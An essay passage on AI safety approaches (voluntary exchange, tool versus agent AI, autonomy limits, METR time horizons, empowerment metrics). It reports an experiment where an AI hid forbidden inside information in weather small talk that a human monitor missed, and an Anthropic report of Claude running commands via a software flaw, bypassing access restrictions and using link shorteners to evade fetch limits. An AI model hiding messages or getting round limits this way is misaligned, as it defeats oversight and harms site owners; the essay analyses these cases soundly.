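| Allow only some actions | Let it spend up to a fixed sum and touch nothing else |
| Explain the request | Specify a dry plot that she can build on |
| Reward cooperation | Pay the supplier only if the plot passes a survey |
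| Monitor effects | Check what it bought and publish a review |

Each technique compensates for weaknesses in the others. A spending limit does not stop the AI from choosing a bad plot to earn its supplier a commission from the seller. Making the supplier's fee depend on a survey reduces that incentive, and bad reviews reduce it further.

Peterson and colleagues think this approach could work for an AI of any intelligence. Their claim is most convincing for limits on what the AI can do, because a bank that rejects payments above a certain sum rejects them however clever the payer is. The other techniques depend more on Ann, who has to know what to ask for and recognise a bad result. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would struggle to instruct a superintelligent AI sensibly, even if it wanted to obey.

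Enforcing the limits also requires secure computers, since an AI that can break into bank accounts has no need to trade. Peterson and colleagues' best example of a secure system is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has a mathematical proof of its security, and it withstood a full simulated attack by a team of experts. A valid proof holds against every attacker, including one far more intelligent than the people who wrote the proof.

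But a proof protects a system only if its assumptions are true. The proof for seL4 assumes that the chip matches its design, and a manufacturer could have built in a backdoor. Peterson and colleagues describe a processor that buyers could check for tampering, but it would run at least ten times slower than an ordinary one, and they thought even a 3 percent slowdown would deter most of the software industry. They hoped that secure systems would grow up beside insecure ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers displaced mainframes.

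Peterson and colleagues expected cryptocurrencies to help, because thieves quickly find any weakness in a program that holds money. In 2016 a hacker diverted about 60 million dollars from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network. Ethereum had worked correctly, but the fund's own code had a flaw. Ethereum's users then adopted a new version of its history in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues regard this as a terrible precedent, because the network was founded on the principle that nobody could override a running program. But the users also corrected an outcome that the rules allowed and most of them thought wrong.

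*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), an updated version of a book written with Miller and Peterson, restates the case in terms of games. Each generation inherits a game from the last and changes it for the next. Future players, some of them artificial, may want things that seem alien to people today, so it is safer to require everyone's consent than to judge everyone's goals. The book also makes an argument against a singleton that applies whatever the singleton's values. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the original version of the chapter on AI, explains that a nuclear-armed country that expects a rival to gain a world-dominating AI has a reason to attack first. It would have the same reason even if such an AI were impossible, as long as its leaders believed one was coming.

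The chapter also discusses the limits of monitoring more openly. In one experiment it describes, researchers gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft and told it not to reveal this, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about investing in Microsoft, the AI replied that clouds were appearing on the horizon. Another AI worked out the hidden warning and changed its investment advice, but a person reading the exchange would have seen only small talk. The chapter adds that much of civilization's stability depends on people being bad at hiding their motives and feeling shame when they break a rule, whereas an AI might hide its motives well and feel no shame.

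### One plot of land

Suppose Ben owns a plot of land that is worth $4,000 to him and $10,000 to Ann, and she buys it for $7,000. Each of them gains $3,000, nobody loses, and no official had to find out what the land was worth to either of them. This voluntary trade is the kind of Pareto improvement that Peterson and colleagues have in mind.

But suppose the plot floods, and Ann would value it at only 5 if she fully understood this. She paid 7, so she loses 2. Ben still gains 3, so the total rises by 1, but the trade is no longer a Pareto improvement. It was just as voluntary as before, but Ann consented because she was wrong about what she would gain.

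The trade can also go wrong when Ann judges the plot correctly. Suppose that her new house will shade a neighbour's greenhouse, at a cost to the neighbour of 8. The three results add up to

$$3 + 3 - 8 = -2,$$

so the trade does net harm even though both parties to it are pleased.

Bargaining with the neighbour might prevent this. Peterson and colleagues cite the economist Ronald Coase's theorem that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. If the neighbour has a right to sunlight, Ann and Ben would have to pay at least 8 for permission to make a trade that earns them 6, so they give up. If there is no such right, the neighbour can offer them 3.5 each to call it off, more than they would gain from the trade. Ben keeps the plot either way, but in the second case the neighbour has paid 7. Without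 the right to sunlight, someone who never wanted the plot could also threaten to build on it just to collect the money.

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that AI agents could cut the cost of bargaining enormously, because they don't get tired and can handle far more details than people can. That would help the neighbour, but not the fish in a stream that the building work pollutes, or the people who will live there in 50 years, unless somebody has the right to bargain for them.

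The Pareto standard also takes the starting point for granted. Abolishing slavery made slaveholders worse off, so it was not a Pareto improvement, and the constitution that Peterson and colleagues admire protected slavery for more than 70 years. They could correctly answer that slavery was never voluntary, but that answer depends on a judgment about what nobody may own. People have to make that judgment before they can say which exchanges are voluntary.

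### The orangutan objection

A reader of the book's chapter on AI objected that voluntary exchange has been good for people but not for orangutans. Orangutans can do some things better than people, but they contribute nothing that people need, so they have no place in human society and people take what they want from them. The reader expects people to end up in the same position among superintelligent AIs, even if the AIs are open with each other and cooperate well. Joining forces with machines wouldn't necessarily help either, since the best chess player in the world is a computer without a human partner.

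The book offers a standard reply from economics, comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or design 100 gardens, while a person can write one report or design two gardens. The AI gives up one report for each garden it designs, while the person gives up only half a report. If the person designs gardens and trades each one to the AI for three-quarters of a report, both gain, even though the AI is better at both jobs.

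Comparative advantage does not ensure that the person can live on what they earn. Here the AI would never pay more than one report for a garden, so the person can earn at most the value of two reports an hour. If the AI could use the land that feeds the person to produce three more reports an hour, it could outbid the person for the land. A person who rents the land might then starve even though every exchange is voluntary, while an owner could charge the AI rent and buy food elsewhere.

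The reader also objected that people make systematic mistakes, so their trades with a superintelligence might not benefit them. Ann's purchase of the flooded plot was bad luck, but a clever seller can profit from buyers' mistakes without relying on luck. Suppose a plot is really worth 6 to Ann, and her estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 8, so she is right on average. At a price of 7, she buys only when her estimate is too high, and she loses 1 each time. A seller who could tell when she was overestimating would charge nearly 8, and she would lose almost 2. An AI that could search through millions of possible offers would find the ones people overrate most, and could do this without lying.

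To prevent this, someone would have to know which trades are really good for people. The reader argued that this requires a systematic account of human interests that also corrects people's mistakes, and that anyone with such an account would already have solved the main parts of the value alignment problem. Ann would value the plot at 5 if she fully understood it, and that figure is in effect Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition for one buyer and one piece of land.

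That objection goes too far for ordinary mistakes. The law already protects buyers without a complete theory of what is good for them, by making sellers disclose known defects and letting people cancel some contracts within a few days. If Ann could return the plot within a year, she would only need to notice the water. But the objection is strong for trades that can't be undone, and for mistakes that nobody would recognise afterwards. An AI might sell Ann a service that slowly changed what she cared about, and she would then say she was delighted with it.

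Duettmann has said that voluntary cooperation should be the overall strategy "whether or not it leads to pareto-preferred outcomes", with good outcomes a welcome extra. This is a coherent defence of letting people choose. But it gives up part of the argument for safety, because Peterson and colleagues recommended civilization as an alternative to a value target partly on the grounds that its exchanges tend to benefit people.

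### Rivals, property and advisers

Peterson and colleagues rely first on checks and balances. If every AI is small compared with the rest of the world, each gains more from following the common rules than from breaking them, and the others can stop any that tries to break them. They also argue that companies and states are already superintelligences with conflicting goals, and that civilization has largely survived them.

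But companies and states are made of people, and they need workers, customers and taxpayers. AIs that check each other might not need people at all. A balance of power among people has done little to protect orangutans, because people can respect one another's property while dividing up the forest. AIs might also cooperate better with each other than with people. The book mentions that AI agents able to read each other's source code could prove how they would behave, and so make promises that people cannot match. It warns against letting them use this ability to exclude people. Its answer is that people, unlike orangutans, can design the rules before the stronger players arrive. It remains unclear why AIs would keep those rules once they no longer needed people.

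Peterson and colleagues concede that civilization serves people only as long as they can offer skills or capital, and they expect human skills to become nearly worthless once machines surpass people at everything. But such an economy would grow very fast, so even a small amount of capital could provide a good living. To give everyone capital, they favour Drexler's idea of an Inheritance Day, when everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Nobody would have to give up existing property. They quote Jaan Tallinn, a funder of AI safety research, who calculated that a single galaxy would provide about 50 star systems for each person alive.

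Peterson and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to divide space equally, since people would disagree about what each part was worth. They discuss the rule that one person cuts a cake and the other chooses, and Poland's privatisation of state companies, which gave 27 million people vouchers for shares in investment funds. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* supports spreading power widely, because doing so increases the gains from trade and makes people more likely to pay for things many of them value. It also warns that highly fragmented government would lose those gains. An owner in a distant star system, who answers to no common authority, might be hard to include in any shared project.

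The larger difficulty is that people would need protection to keep their shares. A deed to an asteroid is worth nothing if the strongest AI ignores it, so property for all depends on the checks and balances it was supposed to supplement. People could also lose their shares through bad trades. Peterson and colleagues foresee this and propose holding most of the assets in trust and releasing them gradually, as parents do for children who inherit young, to protect people from "terribly egregious, early foolish mistakes". This is sensible, but a trustee would have to decide how much people may risk and when they are ready for more. That is a smaller version of the problem of specifying values, because a trustee can get by with simple rules about timing and amounts, at least while dangerous offers resemble ones people already know.

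Good advisers might help people avoid bad trades without a trustee. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Obadia (2026) imagines AI agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate for people and check that others keep their promises. Such an adviser could show Ann the flood records before she bought the plot. She could then decide for herself what the land was worth, so the adviser would need to know a good deal about floods but very little about what gives her life meaning.

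Building a good adviser for Ann is also a much smaller problem than building a good singleton. The adviser serves one person, who can replace it, and its mistakes need not affect anyone else. That advantage shrinks if millions of people use the same model, because they would all make the same mistake at once. Ann also may not choose the best adviser available. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of markets in which AI agents act for consumers, people weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them, and the firms that supply the agents design them to make money.

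If the other side has an adviser too, some of the benefit disappears. A reader who responded to Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's website worried that agents on every side would produce an arms race with no clear gain. This could happen in the original trade. Suppose an adviser costs 1. If only Ben has one, it might push the price up to 9, so that he gains 4 after paying for it and Ann gains 1. If both have advisers, the price might return to 7, and each gains 2 instead of the 3 they would have had without advisers. Neither can safely do without one. Paying for both advisers is worthwhile only if they do more than haggle. An adviser might find out that the land floods, for instance, but Ben's has no reason to mention it.

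## Can powerful AI remain a tool that people direct?

An AI adviser that shows Ann the flood records and leaves the purchase to her is a tool. If she told it to find and buy a good plot, it would be an agent, because it would choose the steps and carry them out itself. Decision amplification needs powerful AI to be usable as a tool, at least for the decisions that matter most. People were debating whether this is possible before modern language models existed.

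### Calculate, explain, stop

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the organisation where Yudkowsky was working on how to give a superhuman AI a safe goal. He criticised the institute for assuming that such an AI would be an agent. A forum member reposted this part of the essay as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* for separate discussion.

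Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. On this account, tools and agents begin with the same calculation. Given a fixed body of data $D$ and a quantity $P$ to maximise, both find the action with the highest score,

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} P(A \mid D).$$

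An agent then carries out $A^*$, whereas a tool reports $A^*$, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions score well, and stops there. For a dam on the Colorado River, $A$ might be a schedule of water releases and $P$ the area of farmland that stays in production. An agent would open the gates itself, while a tool would show the dam's operators the schedule, how low the reservoir would fall by August and some alternatives, and the operators would decide.

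Karnofsky thought this made tools far safer. Google Maps, for example, has no larger aim to advance by tricking a driver. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but its user could inspect the reasoning. Tools could even help with the institute's problem, since researchers could ask one what would happen if an agent had a particular goal before anyone built the agent.

He expected advanced AI to take this form by default, because practically all existing software could run as a tool. He also answered several objections. A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it and explain why, or use a short list of safe actions fixed in advance, such as Google queries. If developers want a tool to help improve itself, they can end the process after a set number of rounds. And a programmer who launches an agent to get ahead of rivals is already ignoring ordinary caution,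 so a theory of safe goals would probably not help, though security measures against such people might.

### The search behind the suggestion

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky saw a problem in the calculation that tools and agents share. He examined a short program, sketched by Karnofsky, that turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores them all and reports the action with the highest score.

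No computer can check every possible plan for a hard problem. If a dam has one gate that is either open or shut each day, there are $2^{100}$ possible schedules for 100 days, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A computer that checked a billion schedules every second would need about 40 trillion years. Real planners, including Google Maps, use shortcuts to find a good answer, and that answer depends on the shortcuts as well as on how plans are scored. To do better than people at hard problems, a planner might have to invent new shortcuts. Yudkowsky points out that researchers needed decades of mathematics and programming to find a way to solve any Rubik's Cube in 20 moves or fewer. A tool that could outdo those researchers would have to be capable of original research, so its internal workings would look much like an agent's.

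Someone also has to define the score. An operator who asks only for as much farmland as possible leaves out the fish downstream. This is the value specification problem on a small scale, but a tool makes the mistake easier to fix. As long as the report shows what happens to the fish, the operator can look at the schedule, add the fish to the score and run the program again.

Yudkowsky also thought that explaining the result would be harder than it sounds. If IBM's chess computer Deep Blue recommended moving a pawn, the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could work out by hand whether the protein would fold as predicted.

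How much this matters depends on whether people can check the answer another way. A laboratory can make the protein and test it, and a computer can verify a mathematical proof that no person could have found. Users of a 30-year plan for a river can run it through independent forecasts and look for errors, but they learn whether it works mainly by trying it.

Adding a requirement that people understand the plan creates a new problem, because the planner's score now depends on what people believe. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The prediction was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost. If the score instead rewards good outcomes and ignores accuracy, the AI has a reason to tell people whatever will lead them to act well. (Advisers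 that persuade are a problem in their own right, whether or not anyone intended it.)

Yudkowsky allowed that a planner that only makes suggestions might turn out to be the best design, but he thought building one safely would take the same expertise as building a safe agent. He wrote that the instruction to only make suggestions is "just more English" until someone expresses it in mathematics.

He also admitted that he had made little progress in saying exactly what human approval adds. As a rough illustration, suppose that one plan in 1,000 is harmful and that reviewers catch nine out of ten harmful plans. An office that approves ten plans a year would then approve a harmful one about once every 1,000 years on average, while a company that approves 10,000 plans a day would approve about one a day. Approval therefore offers far more protection for rare, large decisions than for a constant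 stream of small ones, provided that reviewers can recognise a bad plan.

### Speed and learning

Human approval also takes time. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that this delay will make tools lose to agents in the market, and that agents will also become more intelligent than tools.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a job takes, and the rest of the job becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

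$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}.$$

This never exceeds $1/h$, however large $k$ becomes. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

The case for removing the person gets stronger as the AI improves. Suppose an AI works on a job for nine hours and a reviewer then checks it for one. Removing the reviewer saves a tenth of the time, which may not be worth the risk. If the AI becomes 90 times faster, its part takes six minutes and the review still takes an hour. The job would then be 11 times faster without the reviewer, and a company might accept an AI that makes more mistakes to get that speed.

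Competitive chess in which people team up with computers changed in a similar way. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later the programs proposed the moves and people picked among them. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, even errors like clicking the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Customers also often have little interest in advice. Someone who asks for driving directions, for example, usually wants to reach a place and would be happy not to drive.

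A system that chooses its own data can learn much faster than one that has to accept whatever data people provide. Suppose a farmer wants to know how salty irrigation water can be before it kills a crop, to within a thousandth of the range. The farmer would need results from roughly 1,000 fields whose salinity varies at random. A system that chooses its own tests can start in the middle of the range and discard half of what remains after each result, so it needs only ten tests, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. In general, the number of examples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ can fall from around $1/\varepsilon$ to around $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

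DeepMind's AlphaGo shows the same advantage on a larger scale. It first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, which made it about as strong as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that did not appear in those games. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool.

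However, Gwern counts many things as agency, even a program's choice of which part of a photograph to examine closely. A developer can let a system choose its training examples without giving it any way to spend money or send messages. AlphaGo could learn by playing millions of games and then suggest moves to a human player, who would decide whether to make them. So the argument about learning is a reason to let an AI act during training, perhaps only in a simulation, but a much weaker reason to let the finished product act in the world, except where the AI can learn the job only by doing it.

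A tool that only gives advice can still have large effects. Google Maps doesn't control traffic lights, and drivers are free to ignore its directions, but so many follow them that it changes the traffic it is predicting. Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere have accused navigation apps of making local congestion worse.

### Many services in place of one agent

One answer to Gwern is to let AI systems act, but only on narrow jobs. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described advanced AI as a collection of services. On the Colorado River, one service might forecast snowmelt, another estimate crop losses, a third draft contracts and a fourth check them for mistakes. Some of these could be agents with a limited task and budget. None would have a goal for the river as a whole, although together they could do everything a single very capable agent might do there.

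Such a collection is general because it includes services for building new services. If the parties needed to know how a drought would affect electricity prices, developers could use automated research tools to train a system for that. Drexler expected AI progress to speed up as AI tools helped people design better ones. No individual system would have to rewrite itself, and people could direct the work from outside without approving each step.

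This design separates learning from acting, which Gwern's argument tends to conflate. Developers can pool experience from thousands of systems, as makers of self-driving cars do, then train a new version centrally and release it with its abilities fixed. They can also make it harder for services to conspire against their users by having different systems compete to propose plans while others compete to find faults in those plans. Critics that keep no memory of earlier rounds have little chance to develop a habit of returning favours.

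Drexler returned to these ideas in 2023, after language models had surprised him. He had imagined a separate specialised system for each service, but a single model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought the framework fitted well, because companies adapted these general models to particular jobs. But he conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be too complicated to be worth building. A model that had learned to imitate people could imitate one with dangerous aims. He now thought developers would probably build general agents even though services made them less valuable, and he expected the main threat to come from people who used AI carelessly or maliciously.

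Someone also has to connect the services. Suppose the snowmelt forecast automatically triggers a new crop estimate, the estimate triggers an offer to lease water, and a payment service accepts the offer. Each service does a narrow job, and the water is leased without anyone deciding to lease it. Drexler's structure allows for human decisions at many points, but whoever connects the services chooses whether to include them.

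### Limiting autonomy, generality and intelligence together

If companies have reasons to leave people out, a government could set a limit. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes one based on three properties: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle), and intelligence (how well it does them). He thinks the gravest dangers come from systems that rank high on all three, and that people can manage systems that lack at least one.

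| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
| Autonomous and general, but not very capable | A limited personal assistant |
| Autonomous and capable, but narrow | A self-driving car |
| General and capable, but passive | A system that answers questions and takes no action |
| Autonomous, general and highly capable | An AI that could run a company without help |

Under Aguirre's plan, developers of systems in the last row would face strict liability: they would have to pay for any harm their systems caused, even if nobody could show carelessness. Developers who could show that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable would face only the ordinary rules, under which a victim has to prove fault.

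Suppose an agent would earn its developer 10 more than a tool would, and its expected harm to other people is 15. Without liability, the developer builds the agent. With full liability, the agent would leave the developer 5 worse off, so the developer builds the tool. But a company can pay only what it owns. If bankruptcy limits its expected payments to 6, the developer still gains 4 by building the agent. Aguirre accepts that liability cannot prevent the largest disasters, and also proposes licences, personal liability for executives and limits on computing power. The limits would start at $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations in total for a model and $10^{20}$ per second while it runs.

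Limits on computing power are easier to enforce than limits on intelligence, because very few companies make the specialised chips and the chips wear out. But Aguirre cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, matching a model just over the limit would take about a hundredth as much computation five years later.

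Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *AI Systems of Concern*, propose something similar. They use the name "Property X" for a group of traits they regard as dangerous in themselves: acting like an agent, planning far ahead, and understanding power and how to influence events. They compare it to a power station's carbon emissions, which a society can cut without giving up electricity, and they think AI could provide most of its benefits with little Property X. They judge that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has almost none. They expect limits on Property X to reduce AI's benefits most in long-term financial planning, military operations and scientific research that runs without people.

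Their ratings are judgments, since there is no agreed way to measure Property X. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT low to medium, partly because it had no agency. Developers have since built agents on top of similar language models, so a low rating for a product is weak evidence of what someone could build from the model inside it. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. This is a problem for the plan, because someone else who gets hold of a passive system can move it from the third row of the table to the last. Aguirre suggests training models to be poor at planning, which would make them safer but also worse at the planning a river authority would want from them.

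### The agents of 2026

The first popular chatbots fitted Karnofsky's prediction fairly well. They answered questions, and their users decided what to do with the answers. By late 2026 companies were also using such models as agents that could work for a long time without help.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes on half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that in METR's original tests the length of task leading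 models could complete had doubled every four months. METR has since added much longer tasks and found that models were still improving quickly on work whose results a computer can check.

Time horizons are easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come with clear instructions and need little background knowledge. The fair comparison is with a new freelance worker, since someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner. Failing half the time is tolerable when a computer can test the result and try again, but a river authority can't redo its decisions for 2027.

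The models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgment. Newsroom America describes two such tests. In one, METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best when a computer can check for success, as it can in coding and mathematics.

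This is good evidence for part of Gwern's argument about learning. Models improved quickly where they could try things and get a clear result, and more slowly elsewhere. It also gives people a useful role for now, because they are still better at deciding which questions are worth asking. But METR chose tests that it expected to be hard to automate, and a weakness that models had in late 2026 is a poor basis for a permanent division of labour.

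Drexler's prediction about research has also held up, at least in outline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic, one of the leading companies. According to Newsroom America, METR thought that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. The speed-up came from AI helping with a company's research, as Drexler had expected, and did not require one system to rewrite itself in secret. But people can direct research from outside the loop only if they can tell what is happening in it, and outsiders can see little of Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, and METR reported that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

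Agents have also tested the idea that developers can list a few safe actions in advance. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did very little harm and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

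The link-shortening case bears directly on Karnofsky's 2012 argument that a tool could safely gather data if it used only a few simple actions chosen beforehand. Fetching a web page seems as simple as an action can be, yet the limits on it did not stop Claude from reaching pages they were meant to exclude, because a limit blocks only what it checks for. The spending limit on Ann's AI is more robust because the bank checks the sum itself, which cannot be disguised the way a web address can.

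These cases suggest that an AI with even a few ways to act needs much more careful limits than one that can only produce a report. They don't show that a planner that explains its answer and stops would have done the same, because Claude was acting on websites, and a system with no internet connection could not have submitted a form.

### What developers can build and what customers choose

A company can run a powerful model as a tool by giving it data, removing its access to email, payments and the web, and having it return a plan with alternatives. The user still faces Yudkowsky's problem of checking the plan, but nothing happens until somebody acts on it.

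Keeping it a tool is harder, because anyone who controls the model can turn it into an agent with a short program that carries out the first step of each plan, feeds back the result and asks for the next plan. Jaan Tallinn suggested in 2011 that this would be a trivial change, and Karnofsky agreed that it probably would be. The tool's safety therefore depends on who controls it as well as on how it works, and limiting who controls it is impossible once anybody can download the model.

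Yudkowsky better predicted what people would choose. He observed in his reply to Karnofsky that most software already acted without human approval. Computers reallocate their own memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People tend to overlook this because they mostly notice the programs they interact with directly.

But the pressure to remove people varies a great deal between jobs. If states negotiate over a river for two years and their governors spend the last month reviewing the agreement, skipping the review would save about 4 percent of the time. Few governors would want to skip it, since making the decision is their job. A trading firm that paused for a month would go out of business. Other cases fall between these two and depend on how fast rivals act. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose competitors use AI to make faster and better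 decisions. The executive's own AI keeps giving good advice, until the job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". A military commander whose enemy uses AI has even less time to ask questions, unless governments agree to restrain both sides.

It may therefore be realistic to keep tools for rare, important decisions and let agents handle frequent, minor ones. But minor decisions add up. Suppose that the states vote on a water agreement every five years, and that in between, agents for farms and cities lease water to each other every day within limits their owners have approved. If the leases move 0.1 percent of the farm district's remaining water to the city each day, and none of it comes back, the district will have lost about 30 percent of its water after a year, even though no single lease was large enough to justify a vote.

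## Can an AI increase people's power without knowing their goals?

A price limit may be enough of an objective for an agent that only leases water between votes, but one that also plans harvests and deals with the neighbours needs a broader objective, and writing one brings back the difficulties of value specification. Some researchers think the objective could leave people's goals unspecified. The AI would try to increase what people can bring about, whatever they want. For instance, it would mend a farm's canal gate without working out whether the family plans to grow hay, plant an orchard or sell the land.

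An agent with the goal of increasing people's power would have plenty to do, and its designers wouldn't have to tell it how anyone should live. But they would need a way to measure a person's power without first judging which of that person's options matter.

### Influence without goals

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005 and called it empowerment. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), they described it as "how much control or influence" an agent has. Suppose that a person takes $n$ actions, $A_1, \dots, A_n$, and then observes the state $S_n$. Their empowerment is

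$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_1, \dots, a_n)} \mathrm{MI}(A_1, \dots, A_n;\, S_n),$$

where $p$ is a way of choosing the actions, possibly at random, and $\mathrm{MI}$ is mutual information, the number of bits that the actions reveal about the state that follows. A farmer who can open any one of four gates, each watering a different field, has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If all four gates water the same field, the farmer has 0. The measure concerns potential influence, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain, so the farmer with working gates has 2 bits even if they stay shut.

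The formula doesn't refer to goals, so an AI can compute it for a stranger. But it can also seriously mislead the AI, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show with a simple example in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A person has three moves and might have any of four goals. The AI can block all four goals and give the person a board of seven switches that affect nothing they care about, or it can freeze the board and let them reach whichever goal they like.

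On the board, each move flips one of the seven switches or none, so there are $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, worth $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits. With the useful controls, the person can reach one of four goals on one of three moves, or never reach any. That makes 13 histories, worth about 3.70 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment would hand over the useless board. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories. Klyubin's original version counts only where the person ends up, and the board still wins, by 6 bits to 2.3.)

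### One person's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, put goals back into the measure, but their AI, unlike the robot in an assistance game, forms no beliefs about which goals people really have. The AI has a model of how the world moves from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$ depending on what the AI and the people do. Each person $h$ has a set of possible goals. A goal $g$ is a set of states, such as all those in which the orchard is alive next summer. One axiom, coverage, requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal. The AI also has a model of how each person would act if they had a given goal.

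The calculation starts with how well person $h$ could attain goal $g$ from state $s$:

$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g, \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g, \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[C_h^g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible next states, and $\gamma_h$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts goals that take longer. If the family has a 90 percent chance of saving its orchard in two steps, and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, then $C = 0.99^2 \times 0.9 \approx 0.88$. Heitzig and Potham require $C$ to depend only on what is likely to happen, to be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and to be 1 only once the person has attained it. They also require that the AI can compute $C$ one step at a time, and that $C$ satisfies an independence condition like those used in expected utility theory. Together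 these axioms imply an average over next states, but they allow $C$ to be transformed before and after averaging. The plain discounted average is the simplest form that fits, and Heitzig and Potham call it a pragmatic choice.

A person's power combines these numbers across all their possible goals:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

Each part of this formula comes from different axioms. The sum follows if the labels on goals don't matter, each goal contributes independently of the others, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. A preference for reliability requires the curve inside the sum to bend upwards, so that the same increase in probability counts for more when a goal is already likely to be reached. If delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations gives more power, the curve has to be a power law, with an exponent $\zeta$ above 1. The logarithm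 makes power add up when a person faces two unrelated situations at once.

Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$. A person who can have either of two outcomes for certain then has $\log_2(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$ bit. Now suppose that the person can only choose which of two coins to toss, and that each coin decides between two outcomes. All four outcomes are possible goals, and the person can give any one of them an even chance. Their power is

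$$\log_2\left(4 \times 0.5^2\right) = 0 \text{ bits}.$$

(Neither sum includes a goal that the person's present state already satisfies. Coverage guarantees at least one such goal, and including it would add 1 inside the logarithm and keep power from falling below 0.) Klyubin's measure gives 1 bit in both cases, because the person's action is equally informative about the outcome. Heitzig and Potham's measure subtracts something for the part of the outcome that luck decides. It also ranks the two sets of controls correctly. If discounting is negligible, four certain goals give 2 bits, and the switches add nothing.

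### Power across people and over time

The next step combines everyone's power into one score for the present moment:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

Heitzig and Potham again get a sum by treating people alike and counting each person independently. They also require that adding someone with unlimited power change nothing, because they are concerned with people who lack power. The exponential form follows from the rule about equal delays plus either of two axioms. Under the first, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, as long as the stronger person does not end up the weaker. Under the second, some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can outweigh them. The logarithm again comes from requiring that a single person's power add up across unrelated situations.

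The parameter $\xi$ can be any positive number, so take $\xi = 1$. If one person has 2 bits and another has 0, the score is

$$-\log_2\left(2^{-2} + 2^{0}\right) = -\log_2 1.25 \approx -0.32.$$

If each person has 1 bit, the score is $-\log_2(0.5 + 0.5) = 0$. The total number of bits is the same, but the equal division scores higher.

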